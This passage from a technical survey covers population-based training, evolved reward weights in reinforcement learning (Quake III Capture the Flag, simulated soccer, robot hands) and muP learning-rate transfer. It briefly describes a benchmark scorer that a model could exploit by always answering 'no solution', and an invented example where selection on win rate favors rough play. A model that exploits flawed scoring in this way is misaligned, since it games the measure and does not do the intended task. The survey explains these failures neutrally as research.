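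*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that no PBT variant consistently beats the others and that results depend heavily on the interval between hyperparameter updates. Its program starts with a short interval and restarts with a longer one whenever progress slows, keeping some of the weights but scaling them down and adding noise. On average across eight tasks, it matched or beat five earlier variants without retuning. The program therefore sets the interval too, although people still wrote the rule for when progress counts as slow.

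### Population-Based Post-Training

PBT has rarely been used in the post-training of language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first systematic tests. It introduces a method called PBPT, which trains eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model with reinforcement learning, and compares them with eight independent runs that use the same amount of compute. In each copy, training updates only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

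The experiments cover four benchmarks. Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following. In Gaia2 the model acts as a personal assistant with email and a calendar, and in AppWorld it writes code to operate simulated apps. The Gaia2 runs use a model with 9 billion parameters, and the other runs use one with 4 billion. Fitness is the score on validation tasks, and separate test tasks do not affect decisions about the population.

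Learners run at different speeds, since larger batches or longer answers take more time. Comparing their latest scores would favor the learners that had used the most compute. The method therefore compares a learner that has run for ten hours with each peer's most recent score from that peer's first ten hours. When a learner copies another's weights, it keeps its own elapsed time for these comparisons.

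Only learners in the bottom quarter can change, which means two of the eight. Let g be a learner's gap to the best score b, and s the standard deviation of the scores:

replace the weights if g > max(s, 0.05b)

otherwise alter the settings if g > max(0.1s, 0.02b)

With b = 80 and s = 3, the thresholds are 4 and 1.6 points. A learner in the bottom quarter that scores 79 continues unchanged, one that scores 77 keeps its weights but gets new settings, and one that scores 75 has its weights replaced with a copy of a stronger learner's. The Enigmata validation set has 229 puzzles with two answers each, so a score near 80% has a standard error of at least 1.9 points. Random variation in the score can therefore easily trigger a change of settings, but a learner's weights are discarded only when the gap is larger.

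When a learner copies weights, it picks each hyperparameter at random from its own settings or the donor's. The program then has a 20% chance of altering each setting, usually by multiplying or dividing it by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. After any change, the program waits at least 40 minutes before changing the learner again. On Enigmata, the program could alter 55 settings, including the learning rate, the number of answers per puzzle, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and 35 weights for how often each type of puzzle appeared in training.

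People still chose the ranges, the thresholds and the starting settings, which they tuned over several trial runs. They also had to repair the Enigmata scoring. Originally, a model that always answered "no solution" to one type of sliding puzzle got about half of them right, and the scoring accepted forbidden operations in some arithmetic puzzles. Selection on that score could have favored models that exploited these errors.

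### What the population gained

The population's average test score was higher on all four benchmarks. The table gives the percentages for three of them, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best" means the learner with the highest validation score, which a team would normally keep.

| Benchmark | Independent, average | Independent, best | PBPT, average | PBPT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned start | 75.40 | 78.00 | 77.59 | 78.12 |
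| Enigmata, poor start | 40.87 | 45.86 | 76.40 | 76.74 |
| Nemotron | 49.28 | 56.81 | 60.57 | 62.03 |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 78.47 | 84.73 | 86.90 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83 | 68.35 | 63.18 | 64.24 |

With well-tuned settings on Enigmata, PBPT mainly improves the weaker learners. The best learner hardly changes, so a team that trains eight models and keeps one would gain almost nothing from PBPT. The best independent run beat the best PBPT learner on the AppWorld challenge tasks. The gains for a single chosen model are much clearer on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld tasks. A second Nemotron run with a different random seed averaged 59.76, close to the first run's average.

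PBPT helps most when the initial settings are poor. Xu and colleagues doubled the Enigmata learning rate, allowed larger updates and made several other plausible but poor choices. Independent runs with these settings improved at first, then collapsed. PBPT ended at 76.40, slightly above the average of independent runs that had started from good settings.

Most of this recovery came from copying weights. Without any changes to the settings, the population still reached 70.07 from the poor start, so copying accounts for about 29 of the 36 points gained. From the tuned start, copying alone gave 77.73, no worse than the full method. On Nemotron, changing settings without copying weights reached only 52.19. In these experiments, PBPT mainly rescues failing runs, and searching for better hyperparameters matters most when the initial ones are bad.

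Xu and colleagues also checked whether the population had just found a better fixed configuration. They combined the eight final Nemotron configurations into one, using the median for numbers and a majority vote for other choices, and trained eight new independent models with it. These models beat the original independent runs but did worse than PBPT. The test doesn't separate the effect of a changing schedule from the effect of copied weights, since the new runs had neither. Settings that suit the end of training may also be poor at the beginning, and taking each median separately may produce a combination that no learner used.

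On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early and then fell, while the number of answers per puzzle tended to increase. The population shifted from large, noisy updates that were quick to compute toward smaller, more precise ones. It never converged on one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The eight-member run tried 205 distinct configurations, far more than a person would normally try by hand.

Evaluation temperature complicates the scores. It controls how randomly a model picks its next token during testing and has no effect on training. PBPT could change this setting, while the independent runs kept it fixed, so a better temperature could raise a learner's fitness even if the learner had learned nothing more.

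PBPT averaged 58.60 on Nemotron with the temperature fixed at 0.6 and 60.57 when it could vary, compared with 49.28 for independent runs. Varying the temperature therefore explains at most a small part of PBPT's advantage there, and some of the two-point difference may be chance. On the AppWorld challenge tasks, fixing both the temperature and the length limit for each response lowered the average from 63.18 to 60.33, a drop equal to almost half of PBPT's lead. The copying-only runs on Enigmata also could not change their temperature, but they still beat the independent runs.

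### Cost, and the absence from pretraining

Each group of eight learners used 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours. On Gaia2, each group used 2,880 GPU-hours. The eight independent runs used the same amount of compute, which is eight times as much as training one model. These figures exclude the trial runs used for the initial tuning.

No published full-scale pretraining run of a large language model appears to have used PBT. One obvious reason is the compute required, which also limits other searches at full size. PBT would probably also help less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, where much of its benefit comes from replacing unlucky or collapsed runs, because pretraining runs with sensible settings vary less. It would also still tend to lower the learning rate too soon.

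Some developers instead adjust the learning rate within a single run. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this for a stage of pretraining on images and text. When the loss starts to fall more slowly, the program tries a higher learning rate. If the loss then falls clearly faster, the program keeps the higher rate. If it falls clearly more slowly, the program restores the earlier weights and lowers the rate instead. This method needs no population, but it still selects learning rates by their short-term effect.

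*SOLAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that makes limited changes to an existing learning rate schedule. It tests the controller on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. If the loss jumps sharply, a separate rule restores the last safe checkpoint. *SOLAR* calls this kind of control "notoriously difficult to operationalize" in large-scale pretraining, because a bad change can destabilize a run within a few steps and other damage may appear only later.

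## Letting a population set the weights of its own rewards

The learning rate, the batch size and most of the other settings in the previous section affect how a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a population can also change what its members earn rewards for. The reward at each moment is often a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ

eᵢ indicates whether event i has just happened, and wᵢ is the number of points the event earns. These reward weights are separate from the weights inside the network. The learning rate affects how quickly and reliably an agent (the model that acts in a game or simulation) finds the behavior with the highest total reward, while the reward weights determine which behavior that is. If a goal earns 1 point and a pass earns 0.5, an agent with time for either one goal or three passes should pass. If a pass earns only 0.2, it should shoot.

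Evolving the reward weights creates two levels of optimization:

inner: the agent adjusts its network to maximize its expected total r under its current wᵢ

outer: the program selects the wᵢ whose agents reach the highest fitness F, such as the share of games won

Using the fitness itself as the reward gives the agent little information about which actions helped, because a win comes only once, after thousands of actions. Reward shaping adds points for smaller events, which gives the agent more frequent feedback, but each event then needs a point value.

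### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward by its results. For a given agent, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward is

r* = the r in R that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the history of the agent's whole lifetime of learning from r in one of those environments. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

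Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty animal could not eat, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst even though fitness did not measure thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal ate too rarely.

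A perfect planner would not need the penalty, because it could work out that water makes eating possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that giving an agent goals separate from its designer's helps because real agents have limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when on the same square. The designers wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. With a reward for eating alone, it ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 6 it would have eaten by moving at random. The best reward they found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not tried recently in its current position. With that reward, the bird ate 74.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 115.3 for an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked.

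In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The advantage of a separate reward disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's. If so, the best reward weights depend on the agent's abilities, so weights tuned for a weak agent may not suit a stronger one.

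### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, later published in *Science* (2019). Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base. The agents saw only the screen image and the points they received, and played on randomly generated maps.

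An agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing, so the researchers listed 13 events, such as picking up the flag, capturing it, tagging an opponent, being tagged and conceding a capture. The game's own scoring gives 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging a flag carrier and 1 each for three other events. The remaining seven, including a capture by the opponents, earn no points.

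The 30 agents in the population started with random reward weights. These were positive for desirable events and negative for undesirable ones, with sizes between 0.1 and 10. Population-based training then adjusted the weights along with the learning rate and several other training settings.

The program compared two agents by their Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from past results. It estimated how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat two copies of the other. The threshold for copying was a win probability of 70%, which presumably means that the stronger team had to be expected to win at least that often. This corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points per player. The weaker agent took over the stronger one's network, reward weights and other settings, and nearly every copied value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The new agent then played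 1,000 games before it could change again.

Over 450,000 games, the weight for picking up the opponents' flag started high and then fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled, and the agents defended their base more often toward the end of training.

Jaderberg and colleagues then ran tournaments with 40 people with experience of first-person games. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then in just 5% of games. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers won consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes, but on random maps they won only 25% of games even after 12 hours.

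Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and reaction speed. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, while people took 559. With their accuracy cut to a human level, they still won more often than people did.

To isolate the effect of evolved rewards, the researchers trained two populations that differed only in whether the agents used the game's own points or evolved weights. They tested both on a task that measures navigation and cooperation rather than winning, in which two copies of an agent fetch flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents. The agents with standard points scored 14 flags per match, as many as the game's scripted bots, and those with evolved weights scored 23. The full agent, which also had a memory operating at two speeds, scored 37.

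The comparison may also overstate the benefit of evolving the weights, because the game's points were designed to keep score for human players, not to train agents. None of the comparison agents trained from scratch with the final evolved weights held fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better weights and how much from changing them during training.

### Soccer and simulated robots

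In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), 32 agents played two-against-two soccer with simple simulated bodies. They earned rewards for scoring, for moving toward the ball and for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. Each of these four terms had its own evolving weight and discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. An agent's fitness was its Elo rating, calculated from match results. An agent could copy another if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47%.

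The reward for running to the ball soon lost importance. The penalty for conceding fell toward zero and rose again late in training, so the agents learned to attack first and defend later. Passing was not among the rewarded events, but passes of more than 10 meters became much more common. Liu and colleagues tested passing by placing a player with the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate to the left or the right. Early in training, the player completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 in 100 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, it completed 76 and 56.

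Even win rate is an ambiguous measure of fitness, because it depends on which opponents are in the population. Among the teams Liu and colleagues used for evaluation, A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Yet the Elo ratings ranked B first and predicted that it would beat A 62% of the time.

Rewarding more events can also make the search harder. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), extra rewards meant to encourage teamwork made the players worse overall, and the ball moved toward the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. A population of 16 seemed too small to tune the longer list of settings.

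In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) kept the reward weights fixed within each run. Their program, AutoRL, trained up to 1,000 agents from scratch, 100 at a time, and used a Gaussian process to choose the weights for each new agent. The rewards combined terms for progress, effort, impact and staying upright. Fitness was either a simple measure, such as distance traveled, or the standard hand-weighted score for the task. On a simulated humanoid, tuning the reward weights for distance beat tuning the learning settings by 489% with one reinforcement-learning algorithm, SAC. The gain was small on simpler tasks.

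The weights it found varied with the learning algorithm, so they do not seem to describe good walking in general. With distance as the fitness, the humanoid's weights were 0.91 for speed and 0.34 for impact under SAC, but 0.19 and 0.84 under PPO. This fits the argument that the best reward depends on the learner, although many weightings may simply work about equally well.

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up an object and turn it. Populations of 8 to 32 agents evolved five reward coefficients along with other training settings. Fitness depended first on precision, measured by a required tolerance that started at 7.5 centimeters and tightened toward 1 as an agent improved. Until the tolerance reached 1, fitness was the fraction of this tightening completed plus 0.01 for each consecutive success, so an agent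 at 4.25 centimeters with three successes scored 0.53. After that, fitness was 1 plus the number of successes.

In the single-arm turning task, none of eight independent runs reached the 1-centimeter tolerance. The best agent from a population of 32 averaged more than 42 successes out of a possible 50. Here are the coefficients of the best agent in one two-arm experiment:

| Rewarded event | Initial | Evolved | Change relative to the success reward |
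|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand closer to the object | 50 | 74.8 | +13% |
| Lifting the object | 20 | 22.1 | −16% |
| Having picked it up | 300 | 414.4 | +4% |
| Moving it closer to the target | 200 | 263.5 | 0% |
| Success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | – |

All five coefficients rose, but their ratios, which matter most because the training procedure rescales rewards, stayed close to the values people had set. The evolved reward weights therefore probably explain little of the improvement, at least in this run. Copying good networks or changing other settings probably explains more.

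### The same win rate with different conduct

Take an invented soccer game with two rewarded events, scoring a goal and knocking over an opponent. Agents can learn a passing style or a rough style, and the rough style scores less but also concedes less:

| Style | Goals per match | Knockdowns per match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Rough | 2 | 12 | 60% |

Agent A has weights of 1 for a goal and 0 for a knockdown. Passing earns it 3 points and rough play earns it 2, so it learns to pass. Agent B has weights of 1 for a goal and 0.2 for a knockdown. Passing earns it 3.2 points and rough play earns it 4.4, so it learns to play rough.

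Selection by win rate cannot distinguish A from B. Either can spread through the population by luck, and if B does, every agent ends up playing rough. If the rough style won 61% of games, selection over enough matches would favor it, however many knockdowns it caused. Subtracting 0.01 from the fitness for each knockdown would make selection favor passing instead. At equal win rates, passing would score 0.59 and the rough style 0.48. But someone would first have to notice the knockdowns and decide how much they matter.

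The robot experiments show similar gaps. When Faust and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand up, the agent selected on the standard score repeatedly jumped and fell, while the one selected on height rose steadily to just above kneeling. The two objectives gave comparable performance, and the difference in style was visible only in the videos. Petrenko and colleagues warn that their agents push the robot arms to their limits, which could damage real equipment. Their reward included a penalty for fast joint movement, but the fitness counted only precision and successes.

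### Whether the agents choose their own goals

Jaderberg and colleagues describe each agent as learning its own internal reward signal. There is some truth in the idea that the agents therefore choose their own goals. The reward weights changed during training, no person picked their final values, and they determined what each agent learned to do.

However, people wrote the list of 13 events, decided which were good and which were bad, and chose winning as the measure of fitness. Raising or lowering a weight by 20% never changes its sign, so evolution could shrink the penalty for being tagged but could not turn it into a reward. A separate program, not the agents, set the weights by comparing the agents, copying the winners and altering the weights at random. Each agent then learned from the weights it had.

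Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, draw a parallel with monkeys, which will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward. The monkeys most likely do this because evolution gave them a curiosity that helped their ancestors survive.

So people let the population set the relative value of the events but chose the overall purpose themselves. The list of events can also change. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 rewrites and combines whole reward functions for tasks such as simulated driving, and human feedback determines their fitness. People still judge the results, but they no longer list everything the reward may contain. As the soccer example shows, controlling the fitness measure does not let people control behavior that the measure leaves out.

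### Reward weights for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models also often combines several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Recent methods use a formula or gradients to adjust the reward weights within a run, without a population.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets reward weights partly by formula and partly by hand. It measures the standard deviation σ of each reward on about 5% of the training data and makes the weight proportional to 1/σ, so that no reward dominates just because its scores vary more. It then doubles the weight for covering the right topics, a manual choice based on results on a development set. If the topic reward had a σ of 0.1 and the length reward a σ of 0.2, the weights after doubling would be in the ratio 20 to 5, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled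 to sum to 1.

*SAW* (2026) recomputes its reward weights during training from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If nearly every answer already earns full marks for format, that reward has a low coefficient and loses weight, while a reward the model is still learning to earn gains weight. This improved results with two reinforcement-learning algorithms on two families of tasks. The choice of weights is delegated to a rule with no outer objective. The rule is based on how much the scores vary, not on whether a change in weights produced a better model. A wide spread of scores raises a reward's weight under this rule but lowers it under 1/σ.

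*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) comes closer to learning the weights. One version guides them using the hypervolume, which measures the quality of the set of trade-offs the model has reached so far. The other optimizes them with gradients. Both beat fixed weights across several algorithms and model families, but they helped little with two 8-billion-parameter models, Ministral and Llama 3.1, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. In such cases, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

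None of these three methods evolves its reward weights. The closest case is the population-based post-training of Xu and colleagues, which evolved how often each type of puzzle appeared in training. That changes how much reward a model can earn from each type, but the rules for scoring each answer stay as people wrote them.

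## Maximal update parametrization: carrying settings from narrow to wide models

A learning rate tuned on a small proxy model often fails to carry over to a wider model, meaning one with more units per layer. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting initialization, learning rates and a few multipliers as width grows, so that the best settings for a narrow model stay close to the best for a wide one.

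### Why the best learning rate drifts

Most deep-learning libraries default to what researchers call standard parametrization. The initial weights have a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, and every layer has the same learning rate. Under these rules the best rate depends heavily on width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, saw it shift about tenfold in small image classifiers between widths of 256 and 8,192. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, swept the rate for language models with 24 layers:

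| Width | Best learning rate | Loss at the best rate | Loss at 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0156 | 3.706 | 3.706 |
| 512 | 0.0078 | 2.961 | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | 0.00024 | 2.574 | 7.247 |

The widest model learned almost nothing at the learning rate that suited the narrowest one. Extrapolating from the narrower models would not have helped much. The best rate halved over the first fourfold increase in width, and halving it again would give 0.0039 at width 2,048, but the loss at that rate and width was 2.902.

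The drift comes from the number of changes that add up in one unit. A hidden unit computes y = Σ wⱼxⱼ over n inputs, each of size about 1. At the start the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the terms partly cancel and y is about √n × 1/√n = 1 in size at any width.

A training step behaves differently. The Adam optimizer, and AdamW with it, divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η whether its gradient is large or small. The gradient for wⱼ is g·xⱼ, where g is the gradient for the unit's output, so for a single example the direction of each change matches the sign of its input:

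Δwⱼ ≈ −η · sign(g) · sign(xⱼ)

Δy = Σ Δwⱼxⱼ ≈ −sign(g) · η · Σ|xⱼ| ≈ −sign(g) · nη

All n terms change the output in the same direction, so one step changes it by about n times the learning rate. At the same learning rate, a layer 16 times as wide changes its output 16 times as much. To keep that change constant across widths, the hidden-layer learning rate must fall as 1/n.

### The rules

If the learning rate of the whole network were scaled by 1/n, the embeddings of a very wide model would hardly learn. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking up one row of a table. It doesn't sum over the width, so each number moves by η however wide the model is. muP therefore keeps the embedding learning rate constant as width grows.

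The output layer sums over n features to score each possible next token, so its learning rate falls as 1/n. Its initial weights also have to be smaller than usual. Training moves the hidden features in directions that line up with the output weights, so the n products of weight and feature change have the same sign. These products add up to about √n if the weights have size 1/√n, which grows with width, but only to about 1 if the weights have size 1/n.

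Attention has a similar problem. It scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. When the lists are unrelated, the sum is about √d in size, so standard transformers divide it by √d. During training, queries and keys become correlated and the sum grows in proportion to d, so muP divides by d instead.

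Here are the rules for Adam, with n₀ for the proxy's width and n for the target's:

| Setting | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, initial variance | constant | constant |
| Embedding and biases, learning rate | η | η |
| Hidden weights, initial variance | 1/n | 1/n |
| Hidden weights, learning rate | η | η · n₀/n |
| Output weights, initial variance | 1/n | n₀/n² |
| Output weights, learning rate | η | η · n₀/n |
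| Attention score | q·k/√d | q·k/d |

Suppose a sweep at width 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.008, and the target model is 16 times as wide, at 4,096. Maximal update parametrization sets the hidden and output learning rates to 0.008/16 = 0.0005, unless someone overrides them, and keeps the embedding rate at 0.008. The standard deviation of the initial hidden weights falls from 1/16 to 1/64, as it would under standard parametrization, while that of the output weights falls from 1/16 to 1/256.

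Later versions cover more settings. The table in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) also multiplies the hidden layers' weight decay by n/n₀ and divides their ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, by the same factor.

### muTransfer

Yang and colleagues named their procedure muTransfer. A developer sets up the large model in muP, tunes a small version of it, and copies the settings to the large model without tuning it directly.

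muTransfer was compared with direct tuning on a German-to-English translation task, using a fixed budget that allowed either 5 random trials on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median score was 35.33 BLEU with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. At the 25th percentile the scores were 35.27 and 33.62, so the main gain was fewer bad outcomes. Training diverged when settings were copied from the narrow model under standard parametrization.

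They tuned a proxy with 13 million parameters to find settings for BERT-large, a text model with 350 million. They tried 256 random combinations of settings for 100,000 steps each, a tenth of the full length, and the search used about as much compute as one pretraining run of BERT-large. BERT-large's test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683 with the transferred ones, and its accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.3% to 87.0%.

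The largest test used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The settings came from tuning a proxy with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, which took about 7% of the compute used to pretrain the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and its overall performance on the evaluation tasks was comparable to that of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. It did worse than the rerun on some tasks, such as predicting the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples (74.7% against 77.1%).

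This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while the muTransfer model used 32-bit because numerical problems had made it diverge repeatedly. And as Lingle points out, beating a baseline does not show that the transferred learning rate was the best for the large model, since nobody swept it at that size.

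### What carries over

According to Yang and colleagues, the settings that transfer across width include the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, Adam's averaging constants, the initial variance of each layer and any constant multipliers inside the network. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), do not transfer, because their best values depend on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model, and muP adjusts only for the model. Yang and colleagues also put weight decay in this second group, although later work treats it as part of the learning-rate rule.

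The theory covers only width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that the learning rate did not transfer under muP to a much deeper image model, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs still did better with lower peak learning rates.

The proxy also has to be wide enough. Yang and colleagues suggest a minimum width of about 256, and Lavie and colleagues report that about 500 is often sufficient. They consider muP's most significant limitation to be that the proxy must train on the same dataset as the large model. An efficient amount of data for the large model is far too much for the proxy, so each trial takes longer than necessary.

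### Lingle's replication

Lingle ran the sweeps that the GPT-3 experiment lacked. The main series used 24-layer models with widths of 128, 512 and 2,048, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. Lingle trained each on 33 billion tokens at five learning rates spaced a factor of four apart. With muP, a base rate of 0.0156 was best at all three widths. The widest model reached a loss of 2.511, compared with 2.574 under standard parametrization after a finer learning-rate sweep.

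A larger series trained 12-layer models with between 2 million and 10 billion parameters on 190 billion tokens. On the coarse grid, a learning rate of 0.0156 was again best at every size. On a finer grid, with steps of a factor of two, 0.0312 was better for the two largest models. At 10 billion parameters, the transferred rate gave a loss of 2.167 and the better one gave 2.161, so a search at full size would have lowered the loss very little.

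Transfer still worked after several changes, including a different schedule, a batch four times larger or smaller, and other activation functions. Four changes upset it. The last column below gives the difference in loss at width 2,048 between the rate that was best at width 128 and the rate that was best at width 2,048:

| Change to the muP model | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Extra loss |
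|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| Trainable normalization gains | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.052 |
| Standard weight decay of 0.1 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.033 |
| Standard attention scaling | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.030 |
| Lion optimizer instead of AdamW | 0.001 | 0.0039 | 0.008 |

Normalization gains are multipliers that rescale each feature after a layer evens out the overall size of its inputs. All four losses are small compared with the failure of transfer under standard parametrization, but 0.05 is still larger than the improvement from many tuning decisions.

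Some of these failures may come from low numerical precision and noise between seeds rather than from width. Every model had attention heads with d = 128, so dividing by √d instead of d only multiplied the attention scores by the same constant at every width. Transfer returned when the parameters and activations were 32-bit and the results were averaged over three random seeds. For the Lion optimizer, averaging over three seeds was enough. A single noisy run of a very narrow model can evidently give the wrong learning rate.

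For the other two cases, Lingle recommends leaving out the trainable gains, which did not help the largest models, and either omitting weight decay from the proxy model or using a version called independent weight decay.

### Weight decay and the alignment assumption

The derivation of the 1/n rule assumed that the changes to a unit's weights line up with its inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured whether this holds during real training. For a layer with weights W and outputs Y, they write the effect of an update as

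‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (a_Δ/a_W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix, a_Δ measures how closely the update lines up with the inputs, and a_W measures the same for the existing weights. muP assumes that a_Δ does not depend on width and that a_W falls as 1/√n, so that their ratio grows as √n. A layer 16 times as wide then needs relative weight changes a quarter as large. Because its initial weights are also a quarter as large, the learning rate has to fall by a factor of 16.

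Kosson and colleagues tracked these quantities in language models with the LLaMA architecture. The ratio at first depended on width, as muP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. From then on, wide layers needed the same relative weight changes as narrow ones.

Large batches help explain this. When a layer with n inputs is trained on a batch of B tokens, each token's own contribution to the update lines up with its input, while the other tokens' contributions interfere. Each interfering term is weaker by a factor of about √n, but B of them add up randomly to about √B times one term, so interference dominates when B is much larger than n. The experiments used batches of about a million tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar, which keeps the alignment high for a while.

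Weight decay then determines the size of the relative changes. Under AdamW, weights grow through updates and shrink through decay until the two balance. At that point, each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay. Standard weight decay keeps λ fixed while muP lowers η. Independent weight decay raises λ by the same factor, so that the product stays constant. In the earlier example, with a weight decay of 0.1 on the proxy:

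| Model | η, hidden layers | λ | ηλ | Relative change per step, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Width 4,096, standard decay | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1/4 |
| Width 4,096, independent decay | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 0.0008 | 1 |

Independent weight decay therefore cancels muP's reduction for most of the run. In runs of 20 billion tokens on models with up to 1 billion parameters, the learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay. This also fits the weight-decay failure in Lingle's table. If the wide model's late updates are too small, it should do better with a higher base rate, and its best rate was four times the narrow model's.

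The remaining effect of muP on the hidden layers is to make relative changes smaller early in training. At 16 times the proxy's width, these changes start at a sixteenth of the size they would have without muP and gradually approach the same level, much as with a longer warmup. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP's learning-rate rule and changing the warmup instead. Transfer was poor with a linear warmup over 10% or even 50% of the run. It was good when they added a warmup factor that rose exponentially from 1/16 to 1, though training was less stable at high learning rates than with muP. For ResNet image classifiers, transfer worked without extra warmup.

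Short experiments can miss the effect of weight decay. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. But their test lasted only 2,000 steps, and they note that weight decay needs longer than that to take effect.

Their main result is another sign that muP can work when its assumptions fail. They studied models that mix attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text and fall outside muP's theory. Developers usually verify a muP implementation with a coordinate check, which tests whether activations stay the same size across widths after a few training steps. The hybrids failed this check, yet for all seven architectures the best base learning rate was the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. The learning rates tested were about a factor of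 three apart, so a smaller shift in the best rate would not have shown up.

### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of muP has the largest effect. Their version of standard parametrization already scales every learning rate as 1/n, so it differs from muP only in the embedding and normalization-layer learning rates, the initial variance of the output weights and the attention scaling. They tried all 16 combinations of these four differences on GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about 1 billion parameters. Each run took 10,000 steps, with about a million tokens per step, and used one random seed.

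To compare the combinations, they fitted the final losses to a formula in the width n and ν, the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate:

L(ν, n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½C·n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

The first two terms give the lowest loss possible at width n. In the last term, C·n^γ is how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best learning rate, and B·n^(−β) is how far the best rate at width n is from its value at infinite width. Three measures of transfer quality follow from this fit.

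The predictability error is the average squared difference between the measured losses and the formula's values. A high value means the losses are too erratic to extrapolate.

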